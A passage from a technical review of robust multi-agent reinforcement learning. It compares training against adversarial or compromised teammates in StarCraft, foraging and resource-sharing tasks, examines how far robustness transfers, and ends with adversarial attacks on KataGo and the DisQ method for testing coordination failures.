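An attacker tries to lower the value of the team now in training, but its band depends on how much it damages the reference team. Each team is part of the environment its attacker faces, so the goal and the band are measured in two different environments, in the sense of the earlier sections. The same sequence of attacks could ruin the reference team and barely affect the new one. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, by contrast, measures reward and constraint in the same games.

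Write $V_{team}(\rho)$ and $V_{ref}(\rho)$ for the two teams' values under attacker $\rho$, and $l$ and $h$ for the lower and upper limits of the band. Kazari and Dán call the attacker's task externally constrained reinforcement learning:

$$\min_\rho\; V_{team}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \le V_{ref}(\rho) \le h .$$

A log barrier replaces the limits with penalties that grow without bound as the attacker approaches either one:

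$$\min_\rho\; V_{team}(\rho) - \lambda \log\big(V_{ref}(\rho) - l\big) - \lambda \log\big(h - V_{ref}(\rho)\big) .$$

In band 2 on 2s3z, $l = 9.65$ and $h = 12.475$, and the StarCraft experiments use $\lambda = 0.1$. When $V_{ref}$ is 11, near the middle of the band, lowering it slightly penalizes the attacker by only about 0.006 per point. At 9.75, near the lower limit, the penalty is 0.96 per point, almost enough to cancel a full point of damage to the new team.

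The program estimates both values from separate sets of games. Near a limit, small errors in these estimates have a large effect. If the true distance is 0.1, an error of up to 0.05 either way can change the main term in the push from 1 to anything between 0.67 and 2. Kazari and Dán prove that a version with carefully adjusted step sizes converges, but they consider those steps too computationally demanding in practice, so their experiments use PPO's clipping rule to keep updates small. If the attacker leaves the band or comes too close to its edge, the program stops optimizing the attacker's goal and pushes the attacker back towards the middle.

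### BATPAL's results

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL, with four bands, against ordinary MAPPO and three robust methods: EIR-MAPPO, RAP's population of attackers, and Gen-Maxmin, whose attacker behaves cooperatively half the time. They also trained a separate "known type" team for each attacker and told it which attacker it faced.

The most useful tests use three attackers, adapted from the 2023 detection work, that no method had trained against. One minimises the team's reward, and the other two also try to look normal. The table shows averages over all three. The StarCraft figures are win rates, and the others are rewards scaled from 0 (the lowest result in the comparison) to 1 (the highest). In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks.

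| Method | 2s3z | MMM | Foraging | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| RAP | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| BATPAL | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Known type | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Excluding the known-type teams, BATPAL had the best average in every task, and without an attack it did at least as well as MAPPO. It took 10 to 19% longer to train than EIR-MAPPO. Every method was tested against the same ten attackers, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker against each finished team. The results therefore do not show how BATPAL would do against an attacker trained specifically against it.

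On 2s3z, BATPAL fell further short of the known-type team against the two milder bands of attacker than against the two more severe ones, probably because a partner that does little damage is hard to recognise. The shortfall was 30 percentage points in band 1, the mildest, 39 in band 2, 13 in band 3 and 3 in band 4. In band 1, BATPAL won 66% of its games, while Gen-Maxmin won 84% and the known-type team 96%. The pattern did not hold elsewhere, and in foraging the shortfall was larger for the two more severe bands. BATPAL also did badly on a map with eleven marines, where it won 29% of its games against the attacker trained on EIR-MAPPO, compared with 51% for EIR-MAPPO itself.

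Removing the belief lowered BATPAL's win rate on 2s3z against the reward-minimising attacker from 72% to 33%. As with EIR-MAPPO, the belief network is the only recurrent part, so removing it also removes the policy's memory. Surprisingly, the win rate was only 34% when the policy received the attacker's true type instead of an estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that the type indicates how severe an attacker is but not how it behaves. Two attackers of the same type may need different responses, and an uncertain estimate may carry some information about the difference that the true type does not.

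Training against four fixed attackers instead of the severity bands gave a win rate of 42%. The bands did better, but this could be due to the bands themselves or to the fact that BATPAL's attackers keep adapting to the team, whereas the fixed ones do not. The win rate also varied with the number of bands, from 16% with three to 72% with four and 79% with five. The paper gives no spread for these figures, so part of the jump from three to four may be variation between training runs.

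### One victim, fixed types and a visible state

Both EIR-MAPPO and the main version of BATPAL assume at most one compromised agent. Kazari and Dán extend BATPAL by treating several victims as a single agent, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A team of ten has 120 groups of three. On MMM, a version trained for three victims won 32% of its games when the reward-minimising attacker controlled two agents and none when it controlled three. Detection extends to several victims more easily, because an observer scores each partner separately. The 2025 detector still recognised nearly every reward-minimising attack on two agents at once in two of its tasks.

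Fixed types, like the fixed groups in Lee and colleagues' training, can be a disadvantage if the attacker changes victims. Suppose a marine's observations favour teammate A over teammate B as the victim by 99 to 1, and the attacker then switches to B. If each new step favours B by 3 to 1, the marine needs five steps before it considers B the likelier victim. The Wolfpack attack leaves its first victim after one step. An agent could allow for such switches by giving them some probability at every step, but it would then never become quite certain about anyone. Li, Guo and colleagues regard intermittent attacks as a straightforward extension, but neither method has been tested with a victim that changes during a game.

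BATPAL's main theoretical results, including the regret bound, also assume that agents observe the full state. In StarCraft, agents see only part of it, so they have little evidence about whether a stalker out of sight is compromised. Agents that observe different things can also reach different beliefs. If one marine retreats because it believes a teammate is compromised, while another still trusts that teammate and advances, the uncompromised agents split up. Training can teach agents to allow for such disagreements, but the regret bound does not cover them.

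## How far the robustness carries over

A team can withstand the attacks it trained against and still fail under other attacks or faults. Designers seldom know which of these a team will meet, so robust training is most useful if it also helps with problems the team never trained on. Lee and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for StarCraft teams, testing nine ways of training QMIX on six maps.

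### Nine training methods on six maps

Every team started from a QMIX model with a million steps of training and then trained for 10 million steps. One continued with ordinary training, one trained with random noise in an agent's observations, and one trained with occasional random actions. The others trained with FGSM's false observations, ATLA's learned observation attacker, ERNIE's smoothness penalty, ROMANCE's population of attackers, the Wolfpack attack (WALL) or the interaction-breaking attack (IBAL).

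The table gives win rates in percent for five of the nine, averaged over the six maps: 3m, 2s3z, 8m, MMM, a battle of three stalkers against three zealots, and 1c3s5z, which adds a colossus (a large walking machine) to stalkers and zealots.

| Attack in the test | QMIX | FGSM training | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 99.3 |
| Random noise and actions | 71.7 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
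| FGSM | 73.9 | 97.1 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 93.4 |
| ROMANCE's attackers | 68.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Wolfpack | 40.3 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 92.0 | 85.8 |
| Interaction-breaking | 5.9 | 9.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 86.2 |

None of these methods reduced average performance when there was no attack. Training against one attack on actions also helped against another. WALL teams had never faced ROMANCE's attackers, yet did better against them than ROMANCE teams did. But training on false observations raised the win rate against ROMANCE's attackers by only three points.

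In the last row, ordinary QMIX won 7.3% of its games on 8m under the interaction-breaking attack, WALL won 13.5% and IBAL 88.4%. Across all six maps, the best result for any competitor was ROMANCE's 39.2% with three stalkers. IBAL training raised the win rate under Wolfpack by 46 points, while WALL training raised it under the interaction-breaking attack by only 8. One likely reason is that the interaction-breaking attack hides teammates from each other, and no competitor trained with whole groups of teammates hidden.

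### Leaving out each method's own attack

Lee and colleagues average all six rows for each map, which gives IBAL a large lead. Most of that lead comes from IBAL's own attack. The next table recalculates the averages without that attack, and then without Wolfpack as well, since Wolfpack favours WALL in the same way.

| Tests included | WALL, 8m | IBAL, 8m | WALL, MMM | IBAL, MMM | WALL, six maps | IBAL, six maps |
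|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 79.0 | 92.4 | 81.1 | 93.5 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| Without interaction-breaking | 92.1 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Without either method's own attack | 93.8 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 96.9 | 90.9 | 93.8 |

IBAL's lead on 8m shrinks from 13 points to 1 when its own attack is left out, and on MMM WALL moves slightly ahead. Without either method's own attack, IBAL leads on all six maps, by between 0.7 and 8.7 points. So IBAL probably does have an advantage over WALL on attacks that neither trained against, but a small one. Its advantage over ordinary QMIX is much clearer, because QMIX averages only 77.7% on the same four tests. (ROMANCE's published average on MMM, 62.9%, is a mistake. The six results behind it average 71.3%.)

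Small differences are also hard to trust because the number of runs is uncertain. The paper reports five, but many entries look like averages of three. For example, under the interaction-breaking attack on 3m, ERNIE's win rate is 5.2% with a standard deviation of 9.02. Three runs of 32 games give exactly these figures if the team wins five games in one run and none in the other two. Five runs of 32 games can't produce that average. Over 96 games, a team with a true win rate of 93% has a standard error of 2.6 points from chance in the games alone, and any differences between training runs would add to it.

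### Disabled and weakened units

Real failures may not resemble any of these attacks, so Lee and colleagues also disabled one randomly chosen unit for the whole battle and, in separate tests, reduced the starting health of the team's units. The table again shows average win rates over six maps.

| Test | QMIX | ROMANCE | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit disabled | 25.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 79.8 |
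| 10% less health | 75.6 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 91.4 |
| 15% less health | 66.0 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| 20% less health | 23.8 | 37.2 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

With one marine disabled on 8m, IBAL won 87.0% of its games, compared with 25.4% for WALL and 13.3% for ordinary QMIX. In a sample game, marines with little health fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then focused their fire on one enemy at a time. With the medivac disabled on MMM, wounded units retreated and the others sometimes attacked the enemy's medivac first. Losing two units was much harder, and no method could cope with it on four of the maps. On the other two, IBAL won 71.0% of games on 1c3s5z and 58.1% on MMM, compared with 50.0% and 27.1% for WALL.

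The disabled-agent test resembles IBAL's training more than it resembles any competitor's. In half of IBAL's training games on 2s3z, the attacker picks one unit at random and overrides its action at every step, so the team practises finishing the battle without one member. This is almost what the test requires, although a disabled unit stands still where its partners can see it, while an attacked unit tends to retreat and its partners can't see it. WALL and ROMANCE teams don't learn to do without a member for a whole battle, because Wolfpack strikes for only four steps at a time and ROMANCE's attackers have a limited budget.

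Lee and colleagues also used this test to tune IBAL. They chose the size of the attacked group and the number of hidden inputs from results with one unit disabled on the 2s3z and 8m maps, and left the settings shared by all the methods at their defaults. IBAL's results on those two maps are therefore probably a little optimistic, but tuning can't explain its whole advantage. On the map with three stalkers, which has no published tuning results, IBAL won 93.5% of its games with one unit disabled, compared with 55.4% for ROMANCE, the next best method.

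It would be useful to compare IBAL with an ordinary QMIX team that trained with one random unit disabled in some games. Zhao and colleagues trained teams similarly, with simulated crashes, but Lee and colleagues did not include Zhao's method in their comparison. If such a team did as well as IBAL, the benefit would come from practising with the fault, and the estimates of mutual information would be unnecessary.

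The health tests are better evidence that robustness carries over, because nothing in IBAL's training weakens the units. IBAL still did best on average, but its lead over WALL was only 7 to 9 points, compared with 42 when a unit was disabled.

The health tests also get harder in uneven steps. On 8m, ordinary QMIX won 54.3% of its games with 10% less health, 52.5% with 15% less and none with 20% less. A marine has 45 health points and loses 6 to each shot from another marine, so it dies on the eighth shot at full health, the seventh with 10% or 15% less, and the sixth with 20% less. The first two settings are therefore almost the same test on maps with only marines. IBAL's win rate followed the same pattern, at 92.3%, 89.8% and 20.0%.

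### Random starts, foraging and MAPPO

Robust play may be harder to learn on SMACv2, which has random starts, than on the standard StarCraft maps. Lee and colleagues tested on three SMACv2 maps, each with five units a side from one of the game's three factions. "Best other" is the highest win rate among the four other robust methods they tested, which did not include ROMANCE or WALL.

| Map | QMIX, no attack | IBAL, no attack | QMIX, interaction-breaking | Best other, interaction-breaking | IBAL, interaction-breaking |
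|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 60.9 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Zerg | 45.3 | 51.6 | 11.3 | 26.5 | 33.1 |
| Protoss | 54.7 | 77.2 | 5.4 | 21.9 | 50.4 |

IBAL won more games than QMIX even without an attack. Training with broken coordination may have made the teams less dependent on a familiar opening. But under the attack it was trained against, IBAL won only a third to a half of its games, well below its results on the standard maps. The estimates are also rough. Many entries are consistent with an average of only two runs, and on the Zerg map the standard deviations without an attack were about 11 points for both QMIX and IBAL.

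In Level-Based Foraging, IBAL helped most in larger teams. Under the interaction-breaking attack, ordinary QMIX succeeded 56% of the time with 10 agents and 54% with 15, while IBAL succeeded 95% and 96% of the time. Random actions and FGSM did little harm to any of the teams there, so those tests can't show which method is more robust.

IBAL's attacker does not use value estimates, so it also works with MAPPO. On three maps, MAPPO alone won between 4.7% and 11.3% of its games under IBAL's interaction-breaking attack. With IBAL it won between 95.0% and 97.4%, and its results without an attack barely changed. These tests covered only random disturbances and IBAL's own attack, so they are weak evidence that the robustness extends to other threats.

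The extra cost is modest, since IBAL takes only about 18% longer to train than ordinary QMIX.

### Thirteen disturbances

Li and colleagues asked whether a team that copes with one disturbance also copes with another. They tested this in four simulators, covering robot hands that handle objects together, groups of quadrotors, traffic lights, and voltage control in a power grid. The simulators model real robots or use real data, but none of the tests involved physical machines. The researchers trained the teams with MADDPG, MAPPO, and HAPPO, a MAPPO-related algorithm for teams whose members differ.

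The study took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and comprised 82,620 experiments:

$$5 \text{ random seeds} \times 34 \text{ configurations} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 27 \text{ tests} = 82{,}620 .$$

The first three numbers give 3,060 trained teams. Each team then went through one ordinary test, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of recovery.

Six of the 13 disturbances altered observations, six altered actions and one altered the environment. The attacks on observations and actions were random, greedy (doing as much immediate harm as possible) or learned. Each came in two versions, a weak one against every agent and a stronger one against a single agent. Even the stronger action attack replaced the agent's behaviour only 20% of the time, so no test included a partner fully under an attacker's control.

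Teams that performed best without disturbances also tended to be the most robust to mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. A team's undisturbed performance is therefore a reasonable guide to how it will cope with slight sensor noise, but not with severe attacks.

Robustness also did not carry over reliably between altered actions, altered observations and a changed environment, or between weak attacks on every agent and strong attacks on one. MADDPG did better than MAPPO and HAPPO against altered actions but worse against altered observations. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage against altered actions to its training, which adds noise to the agents' actions throughout.

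They describe these kinds of robustness as uncorrelated, which is stronger than their analysis supports. Their statistical tests show that correlations are lower between different kinds of disturbance than within one kind, but lower correlations need not be zero. They also seem to have counted the same evidence more than once. The comparison between attacks on one agent and on all agents uses 144 values, but 12 disturbances form only 66 distinct pairs. A full 12-by-12 table would have 144 values because it lists every pair twice and includes each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. Using all of them would make the result look more certain than it is, and the reported result was only just significant.

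None of the teams in this analysis had trained against attacks either, so the correlations may not show how training against one disturbance affects robustness to the others. The StarCraft results are more direct evidence. Teams that trained against FGSM won 97% of their games under FGSM, 71% under ROMANCE's attackers and 9% under the interaction-breaking attack.

### What tuning alone can do

Li and colleagues found that ordinary training settings affected results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. With the best settings for each task, ordinary performance rose by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and recovery by 60.3%, without any training against attacks.

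Some simple changes helped. One was to have the critic learn faster than the actor, so that its estimates keep up with the changing policy. Another was to use a leaky ReLU, which outputs a small signal where a standard ReLU outputs zero. Sharing one network among all agents often made teams less robust, although many multi-agent programs do it by default. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing makes it harder for agents to specialise, and that it relies on partners following the same policy, which is no longer true when one is under attack. In StarCraft, however, sharing improved ordinary performance.

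A team that faces unfamiliar disturbances would probably gain less than the reported results suggest. Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they report, and the best of many configurations usually leads partly by luck. Their version of early stopping has a similar problem. It keeps the saved model with the best combined score for performance, robustness and recovery, so by design it can't score worse than the final model. A designer could use this rule only with a good simulation of the disturbances the team will face.

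The settings helped a method they were not chosen for. Li and colleagues selected them on ordinary teams and then applied them to ERNIE, whose ordinary performance rose by 89.4%, robustness by 65.8% and recovery by 83.0%. The tasks and disturbances were the same as before, so this is evidence that the settings carry over to other training methods, but not that they carry over to other threats.

These results also suggest that a three-point lead of one robust method over another, such as IBAL's over WALL on attacks that neither trained against, could easily depend on settings that suit one method better. Lee and colleagues used QMIX on different tasks, so the size of the effect in their experiments is unknown. Tuning every method equally would be a sensible check.

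### When the attacker can adapt

Lee and colleagues call their test attacks unseen, but these attacks differ from the training attacks only in the random seed. A new seed changes details such as which units the attacker picks, but the attack follows the same rule. An adaptive attack is harder to withstand because the attacker trains against the finished team and can look for its remaining weaknesses.

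With $V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^\xi)$ again for the value of joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi$ under attacker $\xi$, and $\mathcal B$ for the set of possible attackers, any attacker $\xi'$ in the set satisfies

$$\min_{\xi \in \mathcal B} V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^\xi) \;\le\; V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^{\xi'}) .$$

A team's score against one attacker is therefore only an upper limit on the performance it can guarantee. A low score shows that the team is weak, but a high score doesn't prove that it is strong, because a better attacker may lower it. The tests of MIR3 and EIR-MAPPO included new attackers trained against each finished team, but the main comparisons of ROMANCE, WALL and IBAL did not.

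KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Yet researchers trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won against KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo, each against attackers trained against the defended version. The first added positions typical of the attack to KataGo's training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network type was causing the vulnerability.

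| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a new or retrained attacker | Attacker's computing, relative to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Nine alternating rounds | A few percent | 81% | Under 5% |
| Different network | 2.5% | 78% | Not comparable |

The first two defences worked almost perfectly against the attackers they were designed to stop, but failed against new ones that took little compute to train. Most of the new attacks still relied on capturing a ring, but the ring was a different size or had different stones inside it. A human who understood the original trick could have defended against all of these variants. The program had apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea behind the attack.

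The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The last attacker from the alternating rounds still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, so more search was not a complete solution. In the alternating training, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

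Teams in the StarCraft tests could be easier or harder to defend than Go programs. In Go, the attacker is an opponent who can make any legal move for the whole game, whereas many attackers of teams have a limited attack budget. But a Go program sees the whole board and can search ahead, and a StarCraft marine can do neither. The Go results matter most for how teams are tested, because Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. IBAL's 88.4% against its own training attack is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker that had trained on the finished team.

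### When a simple attacker does more damage

A newly trained attacker can also be too weak a test. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies six agents that share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, one unit is available, and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. If $m \ge 2$ agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and each claimant gets $(1-c)/m$. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

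If a team always yields, a selfish agent can exploit it by claiming every unit. The others can respond by claiming too. At $c = 0.5$, an agent that contests a lone claimant gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and the selfish agent gets 0.25 instead of 1. But contesting when everyone is cooperating wastes half the unit, so the team has to judge from past behaviour whether anyone is being selfish. Savcı trained the team against a growing collection of learned selfish agents, then tested it against a newly trained one and against a script that always claims.

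The table shows how much the selfish agent received, as a multiple of its fair share. A value of 6 means it took everything, as it did with an unprotected team. The two columns come from partly different training runs.

| Share wasted, $c$ | Newly trained selfish agent | Script that always claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

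At $c = 0.9$, the trained agent got 20% of the resource delivered, and the script got 66%. The trained agent had learned that early claims led the others to contest, so it cooperated for most of the game and became selfish only near the end. The script kept claiming regardless. When so much is wasted, an agent that contests gets only 0.05, so the team has little reason to keep resisting.

The attacker's learning algorithm had therefore failed to find a much better strategy, even though it was as simple as possible. So Savcı reports the worse of the two results for each team. Tests of StarCraft teams could do the same, using both trained attackers and simple faults, such as a unit that stands still or always retreats.

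Protection against one selfish agent also weakened when Savcı moved the policy from six agents to larger teams without retraining it. At $c = 0.9$, a lone selfish agent took 8.8 times its fair share in a team of 24 (37% of everything delivered) and 20.2 times in a team of 48 (42%). The agents base their decisions on weighted averages of the whole team's behaviour, and one selfish member hardly affects an average over 48. For about the first 30 steps, the others barely contested its claims.

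A delay is costly even if it is short. Suppose a team of $N$ takes $L$ steps to react and then contests every claim. The selfish agent has already collected $L$ whole units, and each later step delivers only $1-c$ in total. Ignoring what it gets from those later steps, it receives about

$$\frac{N L}{L + (100 - L)(1 - c)}$$

times its fair share. At $c = 0.9$, a delay of three steps gives it 1.4 times its fair share in a team of six and 11.3 times in a team of 48. In both teams it takes 24% of the total, but a fair share is much smaller in the larger team.

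Savcı let each agent react to the most suspicious teammate as well as to the average, and showed it who had claimed in the last step. These changes reduced the figure for 48 agents from 20.2 to 6.9. The original policy also worked well in large teams if the number of selfish agents grew in proportion. A policy that works in a small team may therefore fail in a larger one mainly because a single bad partner is harder to notice.

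### Failures without an attacker

Teams can also miscoordinate when every member is working properly. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DisQ, which looks for starting positions from which a healthy team is likely to do badly. It compares how much reward each agent expects. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total, so if one expects 100 and another expects 20, at least one of them is wrong. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

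$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big|\, \max_{a} Q^i(o^i, a) - \max_{a} Q^j(o^j, a) \Big| .$$

The tester plays a test game only if $D$ at the start is higher than in about 90% of ordinary starting positions. Calculating $D$ takes very little time, so it can reject most positions without playing them.

Gross and colleagues combined DisQ with random starting positions and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that led to the worst results. The table shows the percentage of games that failed. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows the destination but can't move, and has to guide another that can. In Spread, agents have to cover several landmarks. Knight Wizard Zombies is a two-agent battle against zombies.

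| Task and training | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Spread, 3 agents, one shared network | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, one shared network | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

DisQ helped in most of the settings that Gross and colleagues tried. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, DisQ and the genetic algorithm together found 1,008 failures in 4,444 games, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. But DisQ made both kinds of search worse in Spread with three agents and a shared network, and had little effect in Knight Wizard Zombies.

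Many failures never produce a large disagreement. In Knight Wizard Zombies with a shared network, 85% of failed games stayed below the threshold throughout. In Spread with two agents and separate networks, 18% did. In another 60%, the disagreement appeared only after the game had begun, too late for a method that checks the starting position.

Gross and colleagues also define failure relative to each team, counting a game as failed if its reward falls within the lowest 5% of that team's results in random testing. Even an excellent team therefore fails about 5% of the time in random testing, so the failure rates can be used to compare ways of testing but not teams. A low reward may also come from one agent playing badly rather than from poor coordination. In Spread with separate networks, agents collided in 48% of failed games and 22% of the others, so failure and poor coordination overlap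 only partly.

The method does not transfer directly to the teams that robust training usually produces. MAPPO's agents usually share one critic, so there are no separate estimates to compare. QMIX agents have separate values, but these are parts of a team value, not predictions of it. In VDN, for example, values of 70 and 30 can add up to a correct team value of 100 without the agents disagreeing. Searching for bad starting positions could still be useful for QMIX teams if the tester ranked the positions another way. Such a search would suit SMACv2 better than the standard StarCraft maps, whose fixed starts leave little to vary.
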